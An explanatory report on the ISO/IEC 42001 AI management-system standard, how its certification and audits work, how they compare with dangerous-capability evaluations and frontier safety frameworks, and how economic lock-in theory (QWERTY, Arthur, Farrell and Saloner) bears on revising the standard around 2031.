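# ISO/IEC 42001 and frontier AI: how early management-system standards become entrenched and whether they fit dangerous capabilities

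## Management-system standards, certificates and dangerous-capability evaluations

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023, and ISO (2023) describes it as the world's first management system standard for AI. An organisation that builds, sells or uses AI can follow the standard, hire an outside firm to check that it does, and receive a certificate if it passes.

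Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is among the companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate in January 2025 as independent validation that it had a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating the risks of its systems. Businesses considering buying access to Claude can find the standard listed among the credentials on Anthropic's support site, next to a certificate for information security.

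Claude is also a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and governments worry that such models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. So the buyer might reasonably ask what the certifier checked before issuing the certificate, and whether those checks covered how Claude could be misused. The certificate concerns how Anthropic runs its AI work and doesn't show what the model can do. Whether such checks could ever assess dangerous capabilities is a harder question, which depends on how standards, audits and model tests work.

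### Who writes a standard

A standard is a document of agreed rules or guidance that lets different people rely on the same screw thread, paper size or audit procedure. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. They can take part in its more than 250 technical committees as participating members, who can vote, or as observers, who can comment but not vote. ISO and the IEC jointly run the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001.

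Under ISO's rules, a simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve a new project, and at least five of them must nominate experts to work on it. Those experts write a working draft, acting for themselves and not as national delegates. The committee then comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus. Every national member of ISO then has three months to comment and vote on the draft, followed by a final two-month yes-or-no ballot. In both ballots, the text passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

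A management-system standard is probably fairly general, because banks, hospitals and software firms in dozens of countries all have to be able to accept it.

### Auditing a bakery and testing a loaf

Most people think of standards as product standards. A standard for cycle helmets, for example, sets how much of an impact the helmet must absorb, and a laboratory can check this by dropping one on an anvil. A product test like this directly measures what a product does.

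ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation plans, runs, checks and improves its work, not for what its products must achieve. It shares its basic structure with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which is the best known of this kind.

Management-system standards follow a cycle called plan-do-check-act. In a bakery with allergic customers, for example, the owner plans by deciding that nuts must stay out of the plain bread, working out how they might get in (a shared scoop, a dusty mixer) and writing a cleaning rule. The bakers do the cleaning and initial a log each time. At the end of the month, the owner checks the log against customers' complaints and finds two complaints from days when the log looks perfect. She discovers that nut pastries and plain loaves share a cooling rack, so she acts by changing the rule for next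 month's plan.

An auditor who visits this bakery reads the log, talks to the bakers, watches them clean and asks what the owner did about the complaints. This is a process audit, which checks whether an organisation has and follows the procedures a standard requires. A product test means grinding up a loaf and measuring the nut protein in it. The results can disagree, because a bakery can keep flawless logs and still sell a contaminated loaf, while a chaotic one may go for months without an accident.

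An audit can also cover a test. The bakery owner may send a loaf to a laboratory every week as part of her own checks, and the auditor will look at whether she sent it and what she did with the result. But the owner chose both the test and the limit for nut protein.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves similar choices to the organisation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces the international text without changing its requirements. Under that text, an organisation sets the boundary of its own AI management system and its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It has to consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. Still, the text defines effectiveness as how far the organisation carried out its own plans and achieved the results it planned.

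The "organisation" that seeks a certificate could be a single department of a larger company, according to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, compares the standard with the European Union's AI Act and an American risk framework, and concludes that under ISO/IEC 42001, context, contracts or the law determine which risks are unacceptable.

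### From the standard to the certificate

ISO does not issue certificates itself but leaves this to outside certification bodies. It defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* distinguishes standards that contain requirements, such as ISO/IEC 42001, from those that only give guidance. Certification bodies can certify only against standards that contain requirements. An organisation may also audit itself or let a customer audit it, but certification requires an independent third party.

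India's accreditation board, NABCB, examines third-party certification bodies using a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Under the rules it lists, auditors interview staff, observe work and read a sample of documents and records, and they must tell the client that sampling introduces some uncertainty. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit in the third.

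Two rules in the checklist largely answer the buyer. The first requires auditors, in the main stage of the first audit, to evaluate whether the management system works in practice and to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures" and has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. The audit therefore involves more than checking documents. The second requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes and services, and bars the client from using the certification mark in any way that suggests a product has passed, so Anthropic could not properly present its certificate as a finding about Claude.

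The buyer still has to trust the certification body. Accreditation supports that trust by formally recognising, usually through a national body, that a certification body is competent. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, a large certification firm that is also Britain's national standards body. BSI (2025) announced this in November 2025, when it already had a Dutch accreditation for the same work.

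Certification bodies have their own standards to meet. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 only in July 2025, half a year after Anthropic announced its certificate. Accreditation is voluntary, so a buyer should check whether the body that issued a certificate is accredited. Anthropic describes its own certificate as accredited.

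The developer pays the certification body, which in turn pays the accreditation body. UKAS's *Standard Terms of Business* include fees for assessments and, for some customers, an annual fee. The British Department for Business and Trade's *MoU DBT and UKAS 2023* (2023) permits UKAS to charge enough to cover its costs. The risk that these payments pose to impartiality is well known in the trade. Accredia (2020), Italy's accreditation body, lists a certifier's dependence on its paying clients as a potential threat to impartiality, and recommends closer surveillance of certifiers that get all or most of their income from one client.

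A certification body may not sell its clients advice on managing AI, carry out their internal audits, or subcontract ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another firm. These rules limit the conflict of interest but cannot remove it, because a certifier that refuses to certify a client may lose that client to a competitor.

### Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a frontier model itself to find out whether it can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Designs vary, but most follow roughly the same steps.

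Testers begin with a threat scenario, which sets out who might do harm, what harm they might do, and where a model would make a difference. For example, the scenario might involve a person with a biology degree who has never handled a dangerous pathogen. This person can already get a lot of information from textbooks and search engines, but would probably fail in the laboratory, when an experiment goes wrong for a reason no textbook mentions. A model would add substantial danger if it could help fix the experiment as an experienced colleague would, but little if it could only repeat the textbook.

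Nobody can responsibly run the scenario itself, so the testers assemble a task set to stand in for its hard steps. It might contain questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, or a practical exercise with a harmless organism. (In computer security the substitute can come closer to the real thing, because testers can build a network and let the model attack it.)

Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal doesn't show what a model could do if someone got past it. Testers may therefore use a version without that training, give the model search tools and software, rewrite the instructions and allow many attempts. If they skimp on this step, the result can easily be falsely reassuring, because a determined attacker may try harder than they did.

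The resulting score means little by itself. If a model answers 70 per cent of the troubleshooting questions correctly, the testers still need to know how practising virologists do on the same questions, and how a novice does with only a search engine. They want to estimate "uplift", the difference that access to the model makes to what a person can achieve. A high score is fairly direct evidence that the model has the skill the tasks measure, but a low score may only mean that these testers, with these tools and this much time, did not find it.

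The developer then compares the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which it has committed to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures become more ad hoc and benefits are harder to weigh against risks. The brief also describes a cruder threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers can use this as a proxy for capability because more computing power has so far tended to produce more capable models.

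The last step is a decision. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers write down the options beforehand, such as going ahead, strengthening the safeguards, stopping development and withholding release.

Comparing the score with the threshold is probably the weakest step. The score is a number, but the threshold is often a written description of how much a model would help a would-be attacker, so somebody has to judge whether the score meets it. Ziosi and colleagues compared the policies of five large developers with international risk-management standards and found that the policies often do not state how evaluation results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that reviews AI companies' safety practices, likewise reported that OpenAI had not explained how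 it defined its thresholds.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The policies that Ziosi and colleagues examined are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes its capability thresholds, the evaluations it will run and the safeguards that the results trigger. Companies adopted the earliest ones on their own initiative. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the start of the practice to September 2023 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, hosted by the British and South Korean governments, made the practice a shared undertaking.

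On 21 May 2024 the two governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government published the official text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces it under the same title (2024). The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and also Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. By March 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve with published frameworks.

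Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, to assess whether a model had crossed them, and to say what it would do if one had. "In the extreme", the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help in building biological and chemical weapons as an example of such a risk.

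The commitments are voluntary, and they came with no equivalent of the auditors and accreditation bodies behind a certificate. A company has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its adherence to its framework. However, the signatories did promise to contribute to international standards and take them into account.

Ziosi and colleagues consider the frameworks specific and quick to change but loosely reasoned, and the risk-management standards rigorous but abstract and not designed for frontier AI. Their study deliberately leaves out most discussion of management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, so its conclusions apply to them only in part.

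### Three open questions

How much weight a buyer should give an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, now and in ten years, depends on three questions. One is how the standard becomes embedded. It is voluntary when ISO publishes it, but countries can adopt it as a national standard, lawmakers can refer to it and buyers can ask for it. According to UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation*, public and private organisations increasingly write accredited certification into their contracts. A supplier that wants those contracts then has little choice but to get certified.

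Another question is whether ISO/IEC 42001 can accommodate dangerous-capability evaluations at all. An auditor could confirm that a developer planned an evaluation, ran it and acted on the result. It is much less clear whether the auditor could tell a rigorous evaluation from a weak one.

If frontier models turned out to need different requirements, national bodies would have to vote to revise ISO/IEC 42001. By then, there would also be certificates, trained auditors, contracts and laws tied to the existing text. The standard is too new for its own history to show how hard such a change would be, but older standards offer some evidence. ISO 9001 has been through nearly forty years of revisions, and standards for information security, medical devices and cryptography have been tested by new threats and, in one case, by a dangerous product from a certified factory.

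## Why a standard in wide use becomes hard to replace

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how an industry can stay with a standard that its members would give up if they could all do so at once. This is called lock-in, and it happens when switching is costly or hard to coordinate, even where a better standard is available. Economists developed the theory by studying machines, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to certificates. They still argue about its most famous example, the typewriter keyboard.

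### Typists and typewriters

Most English-language keyboards have QWERTY at the top left. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who kept rearranging the keys of his typewriter because its metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors soon offered layouts that David considers more sensible. In one, the home row, where typists rest their fingers, held the letters DHIATENSOR, which are enough to write over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better machines were removing the need for a layout that prevented jams.

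David's explanation is touch typing, which began on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Touch typists had to memorize their machine's layout, so QWERTY became more worth learning as offices bought QWERTY typewriters, and the typewriters became more worth buying as more typists learned QWERTY. Because retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys was cheap, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905.

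David concluded that competition had led the industry to settle too early on "the wrong system". This assumes a better one existed, and his evidence for that was US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly showed that retraining typists on a layout designed by August Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. He was more careful about the general lesson, writing that the story was only illustrative and did not establish how much of the world works this way.

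### How an early lead can decide the winner

Arthur (1983) modeled the idea mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at the time and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

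Suppose that an adopter who prefers A values it at a + r × (number who already chose A), and values B at b + r × (number who already chose B), with a greater than b. They will still choose B once its lead exceeds (a − b)/r. If a is 5 more than b and each earlier adoption adds 0.5, for example, B has to be more than 10 adopters ahead. From then on everyone chooses B, and A never recovers. A can shut out B in the same way. Until one shuts out the other, the lead drifts up and down like a running count of coin tosses, so a few chance arrivals near the beginning can decide which one wins.

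Arthur concluded in the later published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that the winner need not be the more efficient technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it. Arthur acknowledged in 1983 that the basic model leaves a lot out. In the model, adopters cannot wait, they have no reason to guess what later adopters will do, and nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

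### Why nobody wants to move first

For ISO/IEC 42001, a better standard arriving when everyone already uses another is a more relevant case than Arthur's model of two newcomers. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) showed that firms with identical preferences and full information will not get stuck with the worse standard in this case. But if each firm is unsure whether the others want to move, all of them may stay put even though all would gain from moving, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

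A year later, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examined a market where many people already use the old standard and users can only switch gradually. The first to switch then bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, which can keep the old standard in place. A new standard may also win too easily and strand the people who still depend on the old one.

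A simple example shows the problem of moving first. Suppose each firm in a large industry values the old standard at 2 + 8 × (share of firms using it) and the new one at 5 + 8 × (share using it). The 2 and the 5 are what each standard is worth by itself, perhaps because it helps the firm catch mistakes. The 8 is the added benefit when every firm uses the same standard, since buyers recognise the certificate and auditors are easy to find.

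If all firms use the old standard, each gets 2 + 8 = 10. A firm that switches alone gets 5, although each would get 13 if they all switched. Let x be the share of firms that have switched. The old standard is then worth 2 + 8(1 − x), or 10 − 8x, and the new one is worth 5 + 8x. The new one is worth more when 5 + 8x > 10 − 8x, or x > 5/16, so it takes over only once about 31 per cent of firms have switched.

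| Share of firms that have moved | Value of the old standard | Value of the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 31.25% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 100% | 2 | 13 |

At the tipping point every firm gets 7.5, less than it had at the start, so the industry has to get worse off before it gets better off. In game theory, staying with the old standard is a Nash equilibrium, because no firm gains by changing alone, but it is not Pareto-efficient, because another outcome would leave everyone better off. The online notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describe lock-in in these terms.

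The better the new standard is, the lower the threshold. If it were worth 8 by itself instead of 5, only 12.5 per cent of firms would have to move first, and if it were worth more than 10, a firm would switch even if no others had.

### Paying for a second audit

A firm can keep its old certificate and add the new one, paying c for the second audit. It then gets 5 from working to the better standard and the full 8 because every buyer recognises one of its certificates, for a total of 13 − c. A firm with only the old certificate gets 10 as long as everyone still holds it. Adding the new one is therefore worthwhile whenever c is below 3, even for the first firm to do it, and the 31 per cent threshold no longer applies. Once every firm has the new certificate, each can drop the old one, save the cost of the extra audit and get 13.

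If the audit is more expensive, the first firm won't add the new certificate. The option to add it still helps if some firms have already left the old standard entirely. If a share x has left, a firm with only the old certificate gets 10 − 8x, so adding the new one is worthwhile once x exceeds (c − 3)/8. This threshold is 12.5 per cent when c is 4. When c reaches 5.5, the threshold is back at 31 per cent and the option makes no difference.

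Management-system standards share a basic structure, which should keep the cost of a second audit, c, low because an auditor can check things like record-keeping once for both standards. But the result also depends on the firm itself getting the extra benefit of 3. A requirement to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon mostly protects the public. If the firm gains nothing from that requirement, even a cheap second audit isn't worth buying unless a customer or a law demands one.

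### The case against QWERTY as an example

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, went back to the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for a general audience in Reason, they recounted that several major libraries could not find the Navy's study of retraining typists on Dvorak, and that they found a copy at a Dvorak organisation. The study reported that 14 typists retrained on Dvorak became 75 per cent faster, while 18 given more practice on QWERTY became 28 per cent faster.

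The study measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the QWERTY group's average over the first four tests with its average over the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone hid almost half of the QWERTY group's gain. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

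That report about Dvorak's role came from Earle Strong, who ran his own test for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s. His ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

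Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute that QWERTY won by luck. Typing contests were common in the 1880s, and typists on other layouts did well in them. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine without QWERTY. Today anyone can change a computer's layout with almost no expense or effort apart from retraining, and few people do.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, object to the theory of lock-in on the grounds that people who see a better option will find ways to reach it. In an example they take from Arthur, technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and 20 after a hundred adoptions, while B starts at 4 and reaches 34. Everyone picks A, although B would be better for a large group. But B's owner could pay early adopters to choose it, and adopters who expected a hundred others to follow would choose it anyway. They also cite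 home video, where Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start but lost to VHS, whose longer tapes could hold a film. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, likewise argues that consumers can coordinate their way out of lock-in. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory experiments and found none.

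Dvorak's supporters have replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had an agenda and left out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. That reply doesn't make the Navy study reliable, and even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a sympathetic web page, calls the study biased at best. A better reply is that Strong retrained people who already knew QWERTY. David's theory would predict his finding that they should not switch, even if Dvorak were the better layout for a beginner. More recently, *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) blames David's article for spreading misconceptions about the keyboard.

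Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that QWERTY is poor evidence of a market stuck with a bad standard. That weakens the claim that lock-in is common, but the switching example doesn't depend on that claim. Showing harmful lock-in in a real case would require identifying a better standard and demonstrating that the gain from switching to it would exceed the cost.

### Laws, auditors and certificates

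Lawmakers can end a stalemate between standards by naming one in a law. Rysman, an economist who models competition between standards, notes that a planner can end delay by eliminating one of two rivals, so that everyone adopts the other. In the switching example, a law requiring the new standard would get every firm to 13 without anyone having to go first. A law naming the old standard would keep firms on it, even if they all agreed among themselves to switch.

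Liebowitz and Margolis are themselves less confident that the ways markets usually replace an inferior product work for legal rules. Someone with a better legal rule has no fully equivalent way to get rich from it, as the inventor of a better product can by selling it.

Certification bodies have also paid to train auditors and gain accreditation for the standard, much as typists had invested in learning QWERTY. They would therefore have reason to resist a replacement that required skills they lack, such as testing frontier models. But they can earn money from audits against any standard, and may well welcome a new edition or an additional certificate that brings in more work. Their influence could therefore favour modest changes while making a fundamental one harder.

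### Three meanings of "locked in"

Calling a standard "locked in" can mean that nothing can replace it, that replacing it is slow, or that its text changes while practice stays the same, and each claim needs different evidence.

The strongest claim about entrenchment is that nothing can replace a standard, and a standard's age doesn't prove it. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish harmless persistence, like always parting one's hair on the left, from persistence in a choice that was reasonable at the time but turned out badly. They reserve the term "third-degree path dependence" for an inefficient outcome that people could feasibly have avoided or could still correct, and they consider only this kind a market failure.

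Replacing a standard can be slow even when every firm wants to switch. Firms that wait for a three-year certificate to expire will take up to three years to switch, just as Arthur's adopters keep their old equipment until it wears out. This delay may be harmless for a standard on paper sizes, but it could matter a great deal for frontier AI because developers can release several generations of models in three years.

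If a standard's text changes but firms' work does not, the switch still looks complete. In the example, every firm would hold the new certificate but still get 10 instead of 13, because its work would be no better. Suppose a new edition required the bakery with allergic customers to look for every place where nuts could reach the plain bread. The owner might add a column to the cleaning log, and the auditor might check that the bakers had filled it in. To learn whether the bread was any safer, someone would have to check whether the nut pastries still shared a cooling rack with it.

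## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how it is audited and revised

ISO/IEC 42001 is 51 pages long. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements that every certified organisation must meet, and an annex lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk, from which organisations can choose. ISO describes the approach as risk-based and process-oriented. In practice, an organisation must make and record many decisions, but the standard rarely specifies what those decisions should be.

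### Two years of work before ChatGPT

ISO/IEC 42001 was written by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of ISO and the IEC's joint information technology committee. The subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 national bodies are voting members, 26 are observers, and more than 800 experts contribute. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and Wael William Diab, also from the United States, chairs the subcommittee. Marta Janczarski, from Ireland's standards body, leads the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001.

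ISO also lists outside organisations that can contribute without voting. They include the European Commission, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, MLCommons (which runs AI benchmarks) and the TIC Council (which represents testing, inspection and certification firms). Neither METR nor the Frontier Model Forum is on the list, though their staff could take part through a national body.

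Work on the standard began on 26 August 2020 and the draft came out on 9 November 2022, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British website that tracks AI standards (*ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, 2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks later. People in Britain could comment on the draft until early January, and ISO did not publish the final text until 18 December 2023, so the experts had about a year to react to ChatGPT. They also knew that governments might take up what they wrote, since a notice on the cover of the final draft says that national regulations may come to refer to such documents (ISO/IEC, 2023).

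Some of the guidance reads as though it was written before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, which has the same text, gives classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction as examples of tasks whose performance an organisation might measure. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention writing prose or code. The examples of what could make a system perform badly are blurry images and background noise. The guidance does mention deepfakes and election misinformation as possible harms.

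### Clauses 4 to 10

The clauses have the same numbers and titles as those in other management-system standards. A hypothetical 60-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications can illustrate what they involve.

Clause 4, on context, requires the firm to work out what affects its AI work, who has a stake in it and what the management system will cover. Under clause 5, on leadership, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Clause 6, on planning, contains the rules on risk, and clause 7 covers support, such as money, skills and records. Under clause 8, on operation, the firm carries out its plans and repeats its risk assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires it to measure its performance, audit itself and have top management review the results. Clause 10 requires it to correct what went wrong.

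The clauses also require every organisation to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue. They give no equivalent instruction about any specific danger from AI, so each organisation has to identify those dangers itself.

### Choosing what the system covers

Clause 4.3 requires an organisation to set and document the boundaries of its management system. In setting them, it has to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, meaning anyone who can affect its decisions or be affected by them. But clause 4.2 lets the organisation decide which of those requirements its management system will address.

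The firm could therefore include its sorting software and leave out its customer-service chatbot. The scope also determines who counts as "top management". If the management system covers only one department, the people who run that department do. In a large AI company, the managers who accept a risk under the standard could rank well below the executives who decide whether to release a model. A buyer should therefore read the scope on a certificate first.

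### Assessing the risks

The firm has to write its risk criteria before it assesses any risks. For example, it might decide that its software's rejection rates for equally qualified men and women can differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The firm chooses both the measure and the limit.

Clause 6.1.2 then sets out the risk assessment:

1. The firm identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives.
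2. It assesses what would happen to the firm itself, to individuals and to societies if each risk materialised.
3. It estimates a realistic likelihood "where applicable" and determines the level of each risk.
4. It compares those levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

The process must also be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the firm repeats it, which is probably the most demanding requirement in the clause. An auditor could use it to challenge a firm that tested its software on 20 applications, or one whose two assessors drew opposite conclusions from the same data. But the clause gives no measure of validity, so the auditor's ability to object depends largely on how well they understand the method.

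In the first step, a firm could overlook harm to people who have no bearing on its objectives. Clause 6.1.4 partly addresses this by requiring a separate impact assessment. The firm has to determine how the software's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and then consider the results in its risk assessment. For example, an employer might use the software to decide which of its existing staff to dismiss.

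The clause on impact assessment sets no threshold for a system's potential impact, although Dhiman describes the assessment as a requirement for systems with a high potential impact. The firm must document the result but largely decides which outsiders may see it. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on these assessments, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require anyone to follow it.

### Choosing the controls

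Under clause 6.1.3, the firm uses its risk assessment to decide how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. It compares these controls with Annex A to make sure it has not missed a necessary one, and it can add controls of its own. It then writes the statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the firm has included and left out. Finally, a designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

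One reason a firm can give under the clause for leaving out a control is that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary. The statement of applicability is therefore only as reliable as that assessment. If the assessment misses a risk, the firm can still use it to justify leaving out the control that would have addressed that risk.

Annex A groups its 38 controls under nine headings, each with an objective. (The heading on the AI system life cycle has two, so strictly there are ten objectives.)

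| Heading in Annex A | Number of controls | Example of what a control requires |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Write a policy for developing or using AI |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Record the computing resources a system uses |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and record possible effects on society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Define tests and the criteria for using them |
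| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Give outsiders a way to report harm |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Make sure people use the system as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities with suppliers and customers |

Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something. Nobody can investigate a failure without records, but an auditor can confirm that a document exists far more easily than judge whether its contents are sensible.

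The control on verification and validation, A.6.2.4, comes closest to a product test. It requires the organisation to define its tests and specify criteria for using them. The guidance in Annex B recommends evaluating the system against the organisation's documented criteria and, if it falls short, reconsidering its intended use or managing the deficiencies. Another control requires the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment, but the organisation also decides which requirements are appropriate. A developer could include a dangerous-capability evaluation under these controls, but neither requires one.

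### When the firm finds a mistake

Clause 9.2 requires an organisation to hold internal audits at planned intervals, which it sets itself. The audits must check whether the management system meets the organisation's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether it works in practice. The organisation must choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, and report the results to the relevant managers.

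If the firm's internal auditor discovers that engineers released an update without testing for differences between men and women, that is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. Clause 10.2 requires the firm to correct the mistake and deal with the consequences, perhaps by running the test late and warning customers. The firm must then consider whether it needs to remove the cause, which involves identifying it and looking for similar cases. After acting, it must review whether the action worked. If the engineers skipped a two-day test because their deadline was the next morning, an email reminding them of the rule is unlikely to stop them from skipping it again.

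A bad outcome isn't necessarily a nonconformity, though. If the software passes with a gap of 1.9 points and the firm followed its procedures, an auditor may have nothing to report, even if an outside expert would call the test far too lenient. But the firm can't use its own criteria to set aside discrimination law, because its AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

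### What the outside auditor sees

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, the first outside audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the firm's documents, including its scope and statement of applicability, check that it has started auditing itself, and decide whether it is ready for stage two. In stage two, they examine whether the firm does what its documents describe. The firm has to deal with any serious nonconformity before it can get a certificate.

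The auditors read only a sample of the records, so they can easily miss a problem. If 10 of the firm's 200 release records show a skipped test, an auditor who picks 10 records at random has a 59 per cent chance of seeing none of the faulty ones. Reading 30 records reduces that chance to 19 per cent. Auditors also use their judgement, and a good one would start with the riskiest releases, so the real chance of missing the problem may be lower.

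After that come the yearly surveillance audits, which need not cover the whole system, and the full recertification audit in the third year.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certification bodies. According to *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*, Genorma's catalogue entry for the draft, its purpose is to enable them to reliably audit organisations that develop or use AI. According to the ISO/IEC JTC 1 summary, auditors need specialised knowledge because AI presents unusual challenges in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. The summary doesn't mention the skill to judge tests of frontier models. Certification bodies can also use ISO/IEC 42006 in schemes that certify AI products, but they would need separate product requirements to audit against.

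### A new edition around 2031

ISO's members must vote at least every five years on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard. If they wait the full five years and then choose to revise ISO/IEC 42001, the calendar looks roughly like this:

| Step | Time allowed | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | | December 2023 |
| Systematic review | 5 years | December 2028 |
| Second edition | 36 months | December 2031 |
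| Last certificates move to the new edition | 3 years | December 2034 |

The 36 months match the plan for the first edition. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023), a standards seller's listing, gives a due date of 26 August 2023, three years to the day after work began. ISO published the text almost four months late. The three-year transition is an assumption based on common practice for management-system standards, as ISO has not set a transition period for ISO/IEC 42001.

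A revision would also need broad support, because it fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If only the committee's 49 voting members voted and none abstained, 13 of them could block it.

ISO can move faster than this. In 2024 it published a technical specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems, and it already lists a project to replace it. A committee can also amend part of a standard without rewriting the rest. *Information technology*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, shows that work on a second amendment to the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, began in October 2025, a little over three years after its publication. ISO has also approved work on a second amendment to a 2022 framework for machine-learning systems.

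These changes don't automatically carry over to ISO/IEC 42001. It relies on ISO/IEC 22989 for its terms but cites the 2022 edition, and only the cited edition applies. To use a later edition, the committee would have to change ISO/IEC 42001 too.

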